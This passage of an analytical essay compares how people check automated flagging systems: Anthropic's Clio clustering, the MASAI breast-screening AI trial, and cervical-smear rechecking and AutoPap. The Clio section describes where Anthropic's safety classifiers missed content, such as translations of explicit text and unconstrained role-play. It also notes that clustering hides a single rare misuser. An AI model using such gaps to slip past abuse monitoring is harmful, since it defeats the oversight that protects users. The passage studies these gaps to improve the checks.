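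When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it keeps the small clusters it would normally drop, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. In one run, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer who read only one would have had no reason to act. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic says it doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

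### Checking the classifiers against the clusters

Anthropic also has safety classifiers that flag single conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes. They took a random sample of conversations, flagged or not, and had a Claude model give each one a "concern score" from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations flagged. The classifiers were probably missing concerning conversations in clusters with high scores but few flags, and raising false alarms in clusters with low scores but many flags.

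The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They had also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless programming questions related to security.

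The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbade. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A cluster's title may not fit every conversation in it, so the unflagged conversations were not necessarily all violations. Claude may also have refused the requests in some of them.

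This is a clever way to find what a queue misses, since the queue itself contains no information about that. A reviewer working through flagged conversations might have noticed the CVs but could never have found the translations. A cluster gives an engineer a description of a whole type of miss to retrain the classifier on, whereas a random sample would turn up one example at a time.

The concern score is the weak point of this comparison, because Tamkin and colleagues treat it as the ground truth though it is only one model's rating. If that model makes the same mistakes as the classifiers, as could happen with Meta's AI labelling, the analyst will see no discrepancy. The comparison also uses averages. If 10 of a cluster's 100 conversations are harmful, a classifier that flags 10 harmless ones instead would still have the right flag rate. To find errors of either kind, people would still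 have to read some individual conversations, chosen at random from clusters that look fine.

### One person at risk

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. In its ordinary form, it would usually discard a conversation that resembled no others or fold it into a larger cluster. Suppose one person planning a real crime is grouped with 500 people writing crime fiction, whose conversations have an average concern score of 1.5. If that person's conversation gets the maximum score of 5, it raises the cluster's average by about 0.007, which no analyst would notice. The safety version keeps small clusters and can trace accounts, but the person's conversation still has to be in the sample, and somebody still has to pick it out.

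Clio also can't determine what a user intends. For example, it can't tell whether someone who describes a plan as a short story is a novelist. Nor can it see what the user does after closing the chat. Similarly, the usage logs in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy couldn't show whether people were watching their agents. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no worrying clusters doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

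With a similar tool, OpenAI might have found in 2025 that its classifiers were flagging too few of a certain kind of conversation about guns. Engineers could then have lowered the threshold for that kind, and reviewers would have seen more of them, possibly including some from Van Rootselaar's second account. The reviewers would still have had to decide for each user whether to call the police.

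## Breast screening: an AI score decides how many radiologists read a scan

OpenAI's reviewers open a conversation only after software has flagged it. In European breast screening, by contrast, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), including the great majority that show no cancer. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women tested whether software could decide which scans need a second radiologist. The researchers then waited two years to see how many cancers both the software and the radiologists had missed.

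### Two readers for every scan

European guidelines recommend double reading because one radiologist will miss some cancers that another would notice. The details vary between countries. German radiologists read independently of each other, whereas in Skåne, the Swedish region that hosted the trial, the second reader can see the first one's verdict. A reader who finds a scan hard to judge can send it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and decide together. The woman then either gets the all-clear until the next round or has to come back for further tests. (Radiologists call this "recall". "Call-back" avoids confusion with the recall of a flagging system.)

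The second reading finds few extra cancers for the time it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first paper (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings, or about 45 hours of work at the paper's assumed rate of 50 scans an hour. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so those hours are hard to staff.

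### How the trial sorted the scans

The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran at four sites within Sweden's national screening programme. From April 2021 to December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Only 172 women opted out. Before each session, the 16 radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

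In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the scan and whether they could see computer marks on suspicious areas. The counts below come from the first 39,996 women in that group.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
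| 8–9 | 1 | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 2 | No | 306 | 0 | |

A score of 10 flags the scan for a second reader. Unflagged scans in MASAI still got one reader. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual, so failures led to more human review. With Meta's ranker, by contrast, a shortage of reviewers means that Meta enforces a decision nobody has checked.

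Readers could see the risk score from the start, but were told to examine the scan before turning on the marks. For the roughly 1% of scans with the highest scores, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They evidently felt free to disagree with the software. Over the whole trial, they called back only 38.9% of these women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

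The scans with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. The flag's recall could be lower than 85%, because that figure counts only the cancers radiologists noticed, and they looked much harder at the high scores. A scan with a score of 3 was read by a single radiologist who knew that the software had rated it low-risk, so the six cancers in the top row are a minimum.

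### Fewer readings and more cancers

Hernström and colleagues counted 61,248 readings for the 53,043 women in the AI group and 109,692 for the 52,872 women in the standard group, a reduction of 44.2%. Scaling the trial's rates to 100,000 scans shows where the saving comes from and gives roughly the following workload.

| Readings per 100,000 scans | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
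|---|---|---|
| First readings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Second readings | 100,000 | 7,900 |
| Readings at consensus meetings (two per scan) | 7,400 | 7,600 |
| Total | 207,400 | 115,500 |

These totals agree with the trial's own counts to within 0.1%. Of the 7,900 second readings, about 7,200 are for scans with a score of 10 and 700 are for scans without a score. At 50 scans an hour, the AI scheme saves about 1,840 hours of a radiologist's time. This conversion is rough, because nobody timed the readings and a consensus meeting surely takes longer per scan than an ordinary reading.

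Almost all of the reduction in workload came from dropping second readings. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would send more scans to consensus meetings, but the rate hardly changed. Dropping every second reading would have cut the workload by about 48%, so MASAI came close to the largest reduction this kind of scheme can achieve while a person still looks at every scan.

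Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262. That is 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists called back almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer, 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. Of all the women called back, 30.5% in the AI group had cancer, against 25.5% in the other group.

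MASAI tested the AI's marks, its scores and the changed workload together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to finding more cancers with fewer readings. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to single reading found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that the difference may come from the software or from how each programme fitted it into its work. All the MASAI scans came from one make of X-ray machine and were read by one fairly experienced group of radiologists, who call back unusually few women by international standards.

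Finding more cancers can lead to unnecessary treatment, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never trouble the woman. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Reassuringly, the lowest-grade "in situ" cancers, which are the most likely to stay harmless, did not increase. Among invasive cancers, though, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

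Invasive lobular cancer was an exception. Radiologists found 31 cases with AI support and 40 without. The difference may well be due to chance, but lobular cancers can look subtle on a mammogram, and an AI that often failed to flag one type of tumour would produce this pattern. A radiologist could not detect that problem from any single scan.

### Interval cancers: what everyone missed

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Often she has found a lump herself. Interval cancers are a good check on triage because a missed tumour keeps growing whatever score the software gave it, and the diagnosis ends up in a cancer registry. A screening programme therefore learns about many of its misses without searching for them, while the benefits agency has to pay people to look for errors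 among its unflagged claims.

As at the agency, figures from the queue can't show these misses. If single readers missed a hundred visible cancers on scans with low scores, the first clear sign would be a rise in interval cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

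MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means that it tested whether the new method is acceptably close to the old one rather than whether it is better. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that two methods are equally good, since it may just have been too small. In a non-inferiority trial the researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method may be, and the method passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the right side of that margin. For MASAI the margin was 20% more interval cancers:

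$$\text{upper end of the confidence interval for } \frac{\text{interval cancer rate with AI}}{\text{interval cancer rate without AI}} < 1.20$$

The upper end of the interval was 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. If the true ratio were 1.18, a programme would have about 32 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. The data fit a sizeable reduction just as well, but the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the fall as nonsignificant.

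With interval cancers in hand, the researchers could finally estimate recall, which doctors call sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

The figure is 338 out of 420 (80.5%) for the AI group and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) for the standard group. This time the difference is statistically significant.

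Overdiagnosis inflates sensitivity, however, because each harmless tumour found at screening counts as both a cancer detected and a cancer present. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 76 more found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. These figures suggest that most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, so AI found them earlier, and others might never have caused harm. The next rounds should help to separate the two, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find later. The types of interval cancer already hint at a real benefit. The AI group had 38 larger than two centimetres, compared with 48 in the other group, and 43 of the more aggressive types, compared with 59.

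Not every interval cancer is a miss. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (68.9%), they saw nothing abnormal even in retrospect. The other 37 (31.1%) were potential misses.

This makes an increase in missed cancers harder to detect. If the Swiss share holds for MASAI's standard group, about 29 of its 93 interval cancers were potentially visible on the screening scan. An 18% rise in the total, the upper limit of the confidence interval, would mean 17 more interval cancers. If all 17 were visible on the scan, the number of visible cancers missed would have risen by more than half. This is unlikely, because the trial's best estimate is a decrease in interval cancers, but a 20% margin on interval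 cancers still allows a much larger percentage rise in misses.

Interval cancer results also take years to arrive. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. In the meantime, the trial team checked that the call-back rate didn't fall below the clinic's earlier average of 2.1%, because a lower rate might have meant that readers were overlooking cancers. They also analysed detection after 80,000 women. The AI group's rate was 6.1 cancers per 1,000, and the team could have stopped the trial if it had dropped to 3.

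### When the software stays silent

A radiologist who opens a scan with a low score and no marks might look less carefully than she would have without the software. This could lead to an omission error, which is a failure to notice a problem because the software didn't point to it. Approval fatigue is different because it sets in after too many prompts.

The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same study. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch four gauges, and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could fail and that the gauges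 were always right.

The aid did not flag 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The discussion in Skitka's report gives 65% accuracy for the aided group, although 2.44 misses implies 59%. Both groups faced the same six events, so the aid's failure to flag them is the obvious explanation for the difference.

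Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid helped whenever it worked, but it made students worse at catching the events it missed. An organisation that looks only at total accuracy would overlook this harm, which could be a bad mistake if the events the software misses are the serious ones.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some received a prompt to verify what the aid told them, and some received training on these errors. None of these remedies significantly reduced omission errors. The training did reduce the opposite mistake, following a wrong instruction from the aid. It may be easier to teach people to question a message than to check for problems when the aid gives no message.

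The result for pairs casts doubt on double reading as protection against bad software. Two readers who both see a reassuring score are not independent checks on it, and in Skåne the second reader also sees the first reader's verdict. But the result comes from students using a joystick and a co-pilot busy with multiplication problems, so it may not apply to two specialists whose whole job is to look at the scan.

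In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms significantly less accurately when decision-support software gave them wrong recommendations. The less experienced were more likely to follow the software. But experience isn't a dependable defence, since Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

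MASAI's designers expected and wanted the score to influence radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-score scans if they knew cancer was rare among them, and would miss fewer cancers on high-score scans if they knew it was common there. This seems sensible, but it means accepting some omission errors on low-score scans in exchange for fewer false alarms.

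Lång and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the software hadn't caused harmful bias, because false positives had not increased. An increase could reveal that readers trusted the software's marks too much, since they would call back more healthy women. It would not reveal too much trust in the absence of marks, which would lead readers to call back fewer women, with or without cancer, and so lower the false-positive rate. The interval cancer results from 2026 are much stronger evidence against serious over-reliance on the absence of marks, at least for the first two years. Lång and colleagues warned that good results could make readers rely on the software more over time.

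Researchers could test this more directly by running the software on the scans in MASAI's standard group, which it never scored, and counting the cancers that two unaided radiologists had found among scans with scores from 1 to 7. If that count were well above the AI group's count for the same scores, the difference would show how many cancers a single radiologist who sees a low score misses.

In everyday screening, radiologists sometimes overrule the AI when it labels a scan normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, covered 461,818 scans, of which the software labelled 56.7% normal. In the group whose radiologists used the AI, some radiologists still sent scans labelled normal to a consensus conference, and this led to 20 cancer diagnoses. That figure doesn't include any cancers that radiologists missed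 because of the label.

### Letting AI clear scans on its own

Radiologists in the MASAI trial read about 5,000 low-score scans for each cancer they found among them, which is roughly 100 hours of work. Reading every scan only once would cut the reading work by only 48%, so a programme has to leave some scans unread by radiologists to cut it much further. This is the reason for the proposal to let AI clear the lowest-risk scans on its own.

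If AI alone cleared the scans scoring 1 to 7, MASAI's numbers imply that radiologists would do about 76,000 fewer of the 115,500 readings per 100,000 scans, leaving their workload about 81% below standard double reading. The programme would miss the six cancers that radiologists found in that group (2.5% of all cancers found, or about 15 per 100,000 women). Radiologists could spend the time saved on women with higher scores or on patients who already have symptoms.

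Researchers have been simulating the idea for years. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, a feasibility study from 2019, used 2,652 scans, 653 of them with cancer. Clearing scans with scores up to 5 would have nearly halved the reading but missed 7% of the cancers, while clearing only those with scores up to 2 would have cut the reading by 17% and missed 1%. A Norwegian analysis, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, gives better figures, based on 99,489 women from ordinary screening. The last column below shows how many scans are added at each step for each additional cancer.

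| Scans that AI alone would clear | Share of all scans | Screen-detected cancers cleared as normal | Extra scans left unread per extra cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) | about 3,700 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) | about 2,500 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 in denser breasts | 77.0% | 33 of 688 (4.8%) | about 500 |

The tradeoff worsens faster than the averages suggest. Going from the second row to the third spares radiologists another 6% of scans but leaves 12 more cancers undetected, equal to four-fifths of the total missed in the first row.

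Unlike a simulation, a trial can show how radiologists behave when the easy scans are removed from their list. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women who had routine mammograms between 2022 and 2024. Under the new strategy, scans that the software rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and call-backs rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

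For every 1,000 women, radiologists would call back seven more and find one more cancer. About 13% of call-backs would still find cancer, so each extra cancer would come with the usual number of false alarms. In the MASAI trial, the extra cancers came with almost no additional false alarms.

The higher detection rate doesn't show that it is safe to leave scans unread. The extra cancers must come from the scans that people still read, with AI support. The strategy might find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 there, find 0.2 fewer among the scans it clears, and still have a net gain of 1.0. Researchers can count those losses because the trial had a paired design (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Each woman's scan goes through both strategies, which shows which cancers the software cleared and ordinary double reading caught. This count leaves out cancers that both strategies missed, and to find those, researchers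 again need data on interval cancers.

Some objections concern what radiologists do besides judging the image. In MASAI's first analysis, which covered 80,000 women, radiologists called back 440 women with scores from 1 to 9, and 114 of them had reported symptoms such as a lump. Software that scores only the scan would not detect this reason for calling them back. This is easy to fix by adding a rule that sends every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist.

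A harder problem is that the evidence for clearance comes from programmes in which people read every scan. Once nobody reads the low-score scans, screening finds no cancers in that group, so monitoring can no longer show whether a software update or a new X-ray machine has started to push visible tumours into it. The first warning might be a rise in interval cancers two years later. Radiologists could reread a random sample of cleared scans, but by the rule of three they would need to find no cancers in 15,000 scans to be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 5,000.

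A tired radiologist who expects one cancer in 5,000 scans seems a weak safeguard too, as defenders of clearance can point out. But she does find some cancers, and a programme that removes her should know how many. Lång and colleagues kept the final decision with radiologists partly because using AI as a standalone reader was legally and ethically uncertain.

For now, screening programmes are adopting AI in ways that supplement or reduce human reading. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use it, largely because they are short of staff, and that further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

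### Who sets the cut-off

In MASAI, the researchers decided that only scans with a score of 10 would go to a second reader. The number of scans with each score depends on how the software's scale fits the local population. The calibration aimed to put about 10% of scans at each score, but 7.2% went to a second reader. Because every woman's scan still had one reader, a discrepancy of this size mainly affects the workload.

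A shift in the scores would matter more if the AI cleared scans without a human reader. A cut-off of 7 should clear 70% of scans if the scale works as intended. It would have cleared 70.8% in the Norwegian data, but 76% in the first MASAI analysis. For every 100,000 women screened, about 5,000 more scans would go without a human reader at the higher rate. Software updates could shift the scores again even if the screening programme kept the same cut-off, which is why Lång and colleagues want a system for monitoring the algorithm's performance wherever a programme adopts it.

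The choice of cut-off is also partly a moral one. Choosing the last row of the Norwegian table over the second means accepting one more missed cancer for about every 500 scans that radiologists don't have to read, which saves them about ten hours of work. A vendor can estimate that rate, but it has no special authority to say whether saving ten hours justifies missing a cancer. That depends on what else radiologists would do with the time, which the screening programme is better placed to know. It also depends on how much risk women are willing to accept, which would have to be learned by asking them.

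## Cervical smears: a legal minimum for rechecking negative results

A federal rule makes American laboratories that read cervical smears recheck at least 10% of the cases their staff read as negative. They therefore look for misses straight away, whereas breast screening programmes learn about many of theirs years later, from interval cancers. A smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A technician called a cytotechnologist, or screener, searches it for abnormal cells that could become cancer. The work is tedious, and the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* described it as looking through hundreds of thousands of cells to find a handful.

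### From "laboratory sweatshops" to a law

A 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article described "laboratory sweatshops" whose lax procedures led to inaccurate results, with about one cancer in four going undetected, according to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative reporters. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that witnesses at a Senate hearing that January put the share of inaccurate smear results as high as 20% to 40%. Senator Barbara Mikulski blamed "overworked, undersupervised technicians". A laboratory that never rechecked its negative results couldn't have known whether its own error rate was that high.

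Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments later in 1988. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* called the press coverage naive and sometimes sensational. Other opponents argued that the new rules would make each test more expensive, according to *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* (1992). This is a serious objection, since rechecking can't help a woman who skips her smear because of the price.

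### What the rule requires

Under 42 CFR 493.1274, laboratories must draw the 10% at random from their caseload and include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must recheck all the slides in each selected case. The standard from New York State's public health laboratory (Wadsworth Center, 2016) applied the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately, so a laboratory couldn't fill its quota from the work of its best reader alone.

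Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the limit is proportionally lower for anyone who spends less than eight hours on the work. Over eight hours, 100 slides allows an average of 4 minutes 48 seconds each. Rechecked slides count towards the checker's limit. A supervisor also sets a personal maximum for each screener, based partly on the recheck results, and reassesses it at least every six months. In August 2026 the Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a stricter New York limit of 80 cervical slides a day, or six minutes each.

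When a patient turns out to have serious disease, the laboratory must also recheck her earlier negative slides. This resembles the Swiss review of interval breast cancers. It can find the most serious misses, but only among women who developed disease and whose later result reached the same laboratory. The person rechecking the slides also knows that the patient developed disease, which makes a faint abnormality easier to see. Mixing the old slides with ordinary negatives would make the review fairer.

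Regulators have enforced the rules at least some of the time. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, they closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994 as a threat to public health, fewer than 1% of those with a certificate. In 2024 inspectors faulted a laboratory for lacking proper procedures to record how many slides its staff examined and how many hours they spent. Inspectors need those records to check whether a laboratory stays within the cap.

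### What a random 10% can find

Suppose a laboratory reads 50,000 cases a year as negative and 250 of them are wrong. A random 10% recheck covers 5,000 cases, including about 25 of the wrong ones. A second reader with a recall of 80% finds 20 of those, and 230 women still have a wrong result. With one slide per case, the recheck takes that reader 50 working days at the legal maximum of 100 slides a day, or two and a half days for each error found. To find half of the errors, the laboratory would have to recheck 62.5% of its negatives.

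The recheck is more useful as a measurement. Finding 20 errors in 5,000 cases gives a rate of 0.4%, and dividing by the reader's recall of 80% corrects it to 0.5%, or 250 errors a year. Without this correction, the laboratory would report 200. Because of chance, a count of 20 is compatible with a true total from about 150 to 390. If the laboratory adds extra high-risk patients to the sample, it has to count them separately and weight the results, as the benefits agency does with its strata.

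Estimates for individual screeners are much less reliable. If five screeners share the work equally, each has about 500 negatives rechecked in six months. On average, the second reader would find two mistakes by a screener with the average error rate and four by one with twice that rate. But the second reader has a 24% chance of finding two or fewer by the worse screener. Over a full year, the expected counts are four and eight, and the chance of finding four or fewer by the worse screener falls to 10%. A supervisor who reassesses workloads every six months would therefore benefit from keeping running totals.

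Random rechecking may also discourage screeners from rushing, since they can't tell which slides a colleague will reread. If a screener misses ten abnormal slides by rushing, the recheck has about a 57% chance of catching at least one. This deterrent effect is hard to measure because that would require counting mistakes that were never made.

### AutoPap: choosing which slides to recheck

In the 1990s NeoPath built AutoPap, an early image classifier for smears. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in September 1995 for use only on slides that a screener had already read as normal, according to FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996). It was not meant to replace the rereading of high-risk cases. In March 1996 the agency that enforced the laboratory rules affirmed that laboratories could use the system to choose slides for quality control,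 according to the trade publication In Vivo (1996).

Suppose that software ranks the imaginary laboratory's 50,000 negatives, and that the top 5,000 contain 150 of the 250 errors and the top 4,000 contain 140. The laboratory could then use its 5,000 rechecks in three ways.

| Slides rechecked | Errors among them | Errors found at 80% recall | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random | 25 | 20 | 230 |
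| 5,000 with the highest scores | 150 | 120 | 130 |
| 4,000 with the highest scores, plus 1,000 at random from the rest | 142 | 114 | 136 |

Ranking finds six times as many errors for the same work. But the 120 errors, like those from any review queue, can't be used to estimate how many remain in the other 45,000 slides. The ranked recheck also distorts comparisons between screeners, because the software may pick more slides from one person's pile than from another's. And if screeners learn which slides tend to score low, they will know which of their results are unlikely to be rechecked.

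The mixed scheme misses about six of the 120 corrections but gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate among the lower-scoring slides. The estimate is imprecise. Even if rechecking the 1,000 random slides found no errors, the upper limit under the rule of three would be about 140 errors that a second reader could find among the 46,000 lower-scoring slides. The scheme still seems worthwhile for a laboratory that wants both to correct errors and to estimate their rate.

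### A quarter of slides with no reader

NeoPath also wanted AutoPap to read slides first, so that people could skip some of them. FDA's advisory panel rejected this use in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with conventional reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The company later submitted data from about 31,500 slides, as Citeline's *In Brief* reported, and in January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions.

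The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. According to the approval statement, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. It also had to pick at least 15% for a second manual review. The approval did not cover slides that the laboratory considered high-risk.

Of 50,000 slides, up to 12,500 could go into storage without anybody looking at them, and at least 7,500 would get a second reading. People would do about 45,000 readings, compared with roughly 55,000 under the ordinary scheme, including the 10% recheck. That is about 18% fewer if the second reviews replace the recheck. AutoPap was allowed to clear slides on its own 23 years before the MASAI trial began, yet in MASAI a radiologist still read every scan.

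The supporting study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and found fewer missed abnormalities and fewer false alarms with AutoPap than with ordinary practice, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. As in the Córdoba breast screening trial, results could have improved overall but worsened among the slides that the software cleared.

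Rechecking what screeners read as negative can't reveal those losses, because no screener read the slides. Federal inspectors are supposed to ask laboratories with such devices how they make sure that the right slides go into storage. One good answer would be to have people read a random sample of the stored slides. If they read 500 of the 12,500 and found nothing abnormal, the laboratory could be reasonably sure that the software had wrongly cleared no more than about 75 slides that a reader would catch.

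BD, the medical technology company that now holds the AutoPap approval, still sells a system called FocalPoint that it says ranks slides by potential abnormality.

### What newer systems ask of the reader

Other systems, such as Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System*, pick out areas of a slide for a person to examine under the microscope. A screener who sees nothing abnormal in them can call the case negative, which counts as half a slide toward her daily limit. If she does see something, she must examine the whole slide, and the case counts as 1.5, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A screener could therefore clear up to 200 slides a day, at less than two and a half minutes each. Because a suspicious slide uses three times as much of her limit, she has an incentive to call slides negative near the end of a shift.

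Hologic's Genius system scans the slide and shows the reader a gallery of suspicious cells beside an image of the whole sample. The gallery has 30 main images and up to 30 more, chosen from 5,000 to 100,000 cells. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the reader must look through the entire gallery before deciding, and must go back to the glass slide and microscope if she is unsure. A person reviews every slide but may never look closely at most of its cells.

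Hologic tested the system on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist read every slide at their site by microscope and later with Genius. A separate panel supplied the correct answers. The table shows how often the teams correctly identified high-grade precancer or cancer.

| Laboratory | Microscope alone | With Genius |
|---|---|---|
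| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| All | 74.0% | 81.5% |

With Genius, the teams got 64 more of these 858 readings right, but laboratory 3 accounted for 60 of the 64. Laboratory 2, whose readers did best with a microscope, did significantly worse with the software. Genius seems to have narrowed the differences in accuracy between the four laboratories, which would help women whose smears go to a weak laboratory and might harm those whose smears go to a strong one. Teams also raised more false alarms with Genius, reporting high-grade disease or cancer in 0.9% of readings of slides that the panel judged normal, compared with 0.3% without it.

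Nearly half of the slides were abnormal, so the study can't show how readers cope with the long runs of harmless galleries in routine work.

### The checker misses things too

The same data allow a test of the 80% recall assumed for the second reader. With a microscope, the teams read 54 slides as normal that the panel considered possible high-grade disease, definite high-grade disease or cancer. (Some slides are counted more than once because different teams read them.) When the same teams read those slides with Genius, they found an abnormality in 43 (80%). Across all slides with findings this serious, they found an abnormality with Genius 96% of the time.

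The slides that a first reader misses are harder than average, so a second reader will usually do worse on them than on abnormal slides in general. A laboratory that tested its checkers by planting ordinary abnormal slides would get something like the 96%, and so would underestimate how many errors its recheck misses. However, the teams were checking their own earlier work, and reviewers who had not read the slides before might do better.

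Showing a reader abnormal cells doesn't guarantee that she will recognise them. The FDA reports that in a smaller test of 30 abnormal slides, cytotechnologists found at least one abnormal cell in the gallery every time they looked. In the main study, teams using Genius still called 8.3% of abnormal slides normal. Many of those misses probably happened with abnormal cells on the screen, but 30 slides are too few to be sure. By the rule of three, the gallery could still fail to show any abnormal cells for up to 10% of abnormal slides.

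A similar problem arises with AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

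Fox and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues on 385 consultations in five countries. In that preprint, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If every note the software flagged really had an error, the clinicians caught about one faulty note in four. If the clinicians were right, about three in four of the software's flags were false alarms. The preprint presents the two figures as bounds on the true rate. It comes from a scribe vendor's own research team, which has an obvious interest in a low one. (Fox's address is at a company too, Composo, but the study evaluates no product of its authors.)

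The standard a checker applies can matter more than how much she notices. Fox and colleagues gave one AI model the same 1,295 suspected errors under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict set and 79.0% under the lenient one. The strict standard left out real problems. In a blind test, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, but also judged all nine rejected ones in the test to be real failures.

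Smear laboratories have the same difficulty with borderline slides. In the Genius study, of the slides the panel judged borderline, teams using a microscope called only 41% borderline and 26% normal. A laboratory that counts every such disagreement as an error will report a much higher error rate than one that counts only missed high-grade disease, even if their screeners are equally good. To compare the two rates, a regulator would need to know which disagreements each laboratory counted.

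## TD Bank: transactions that no monitoring rule examined

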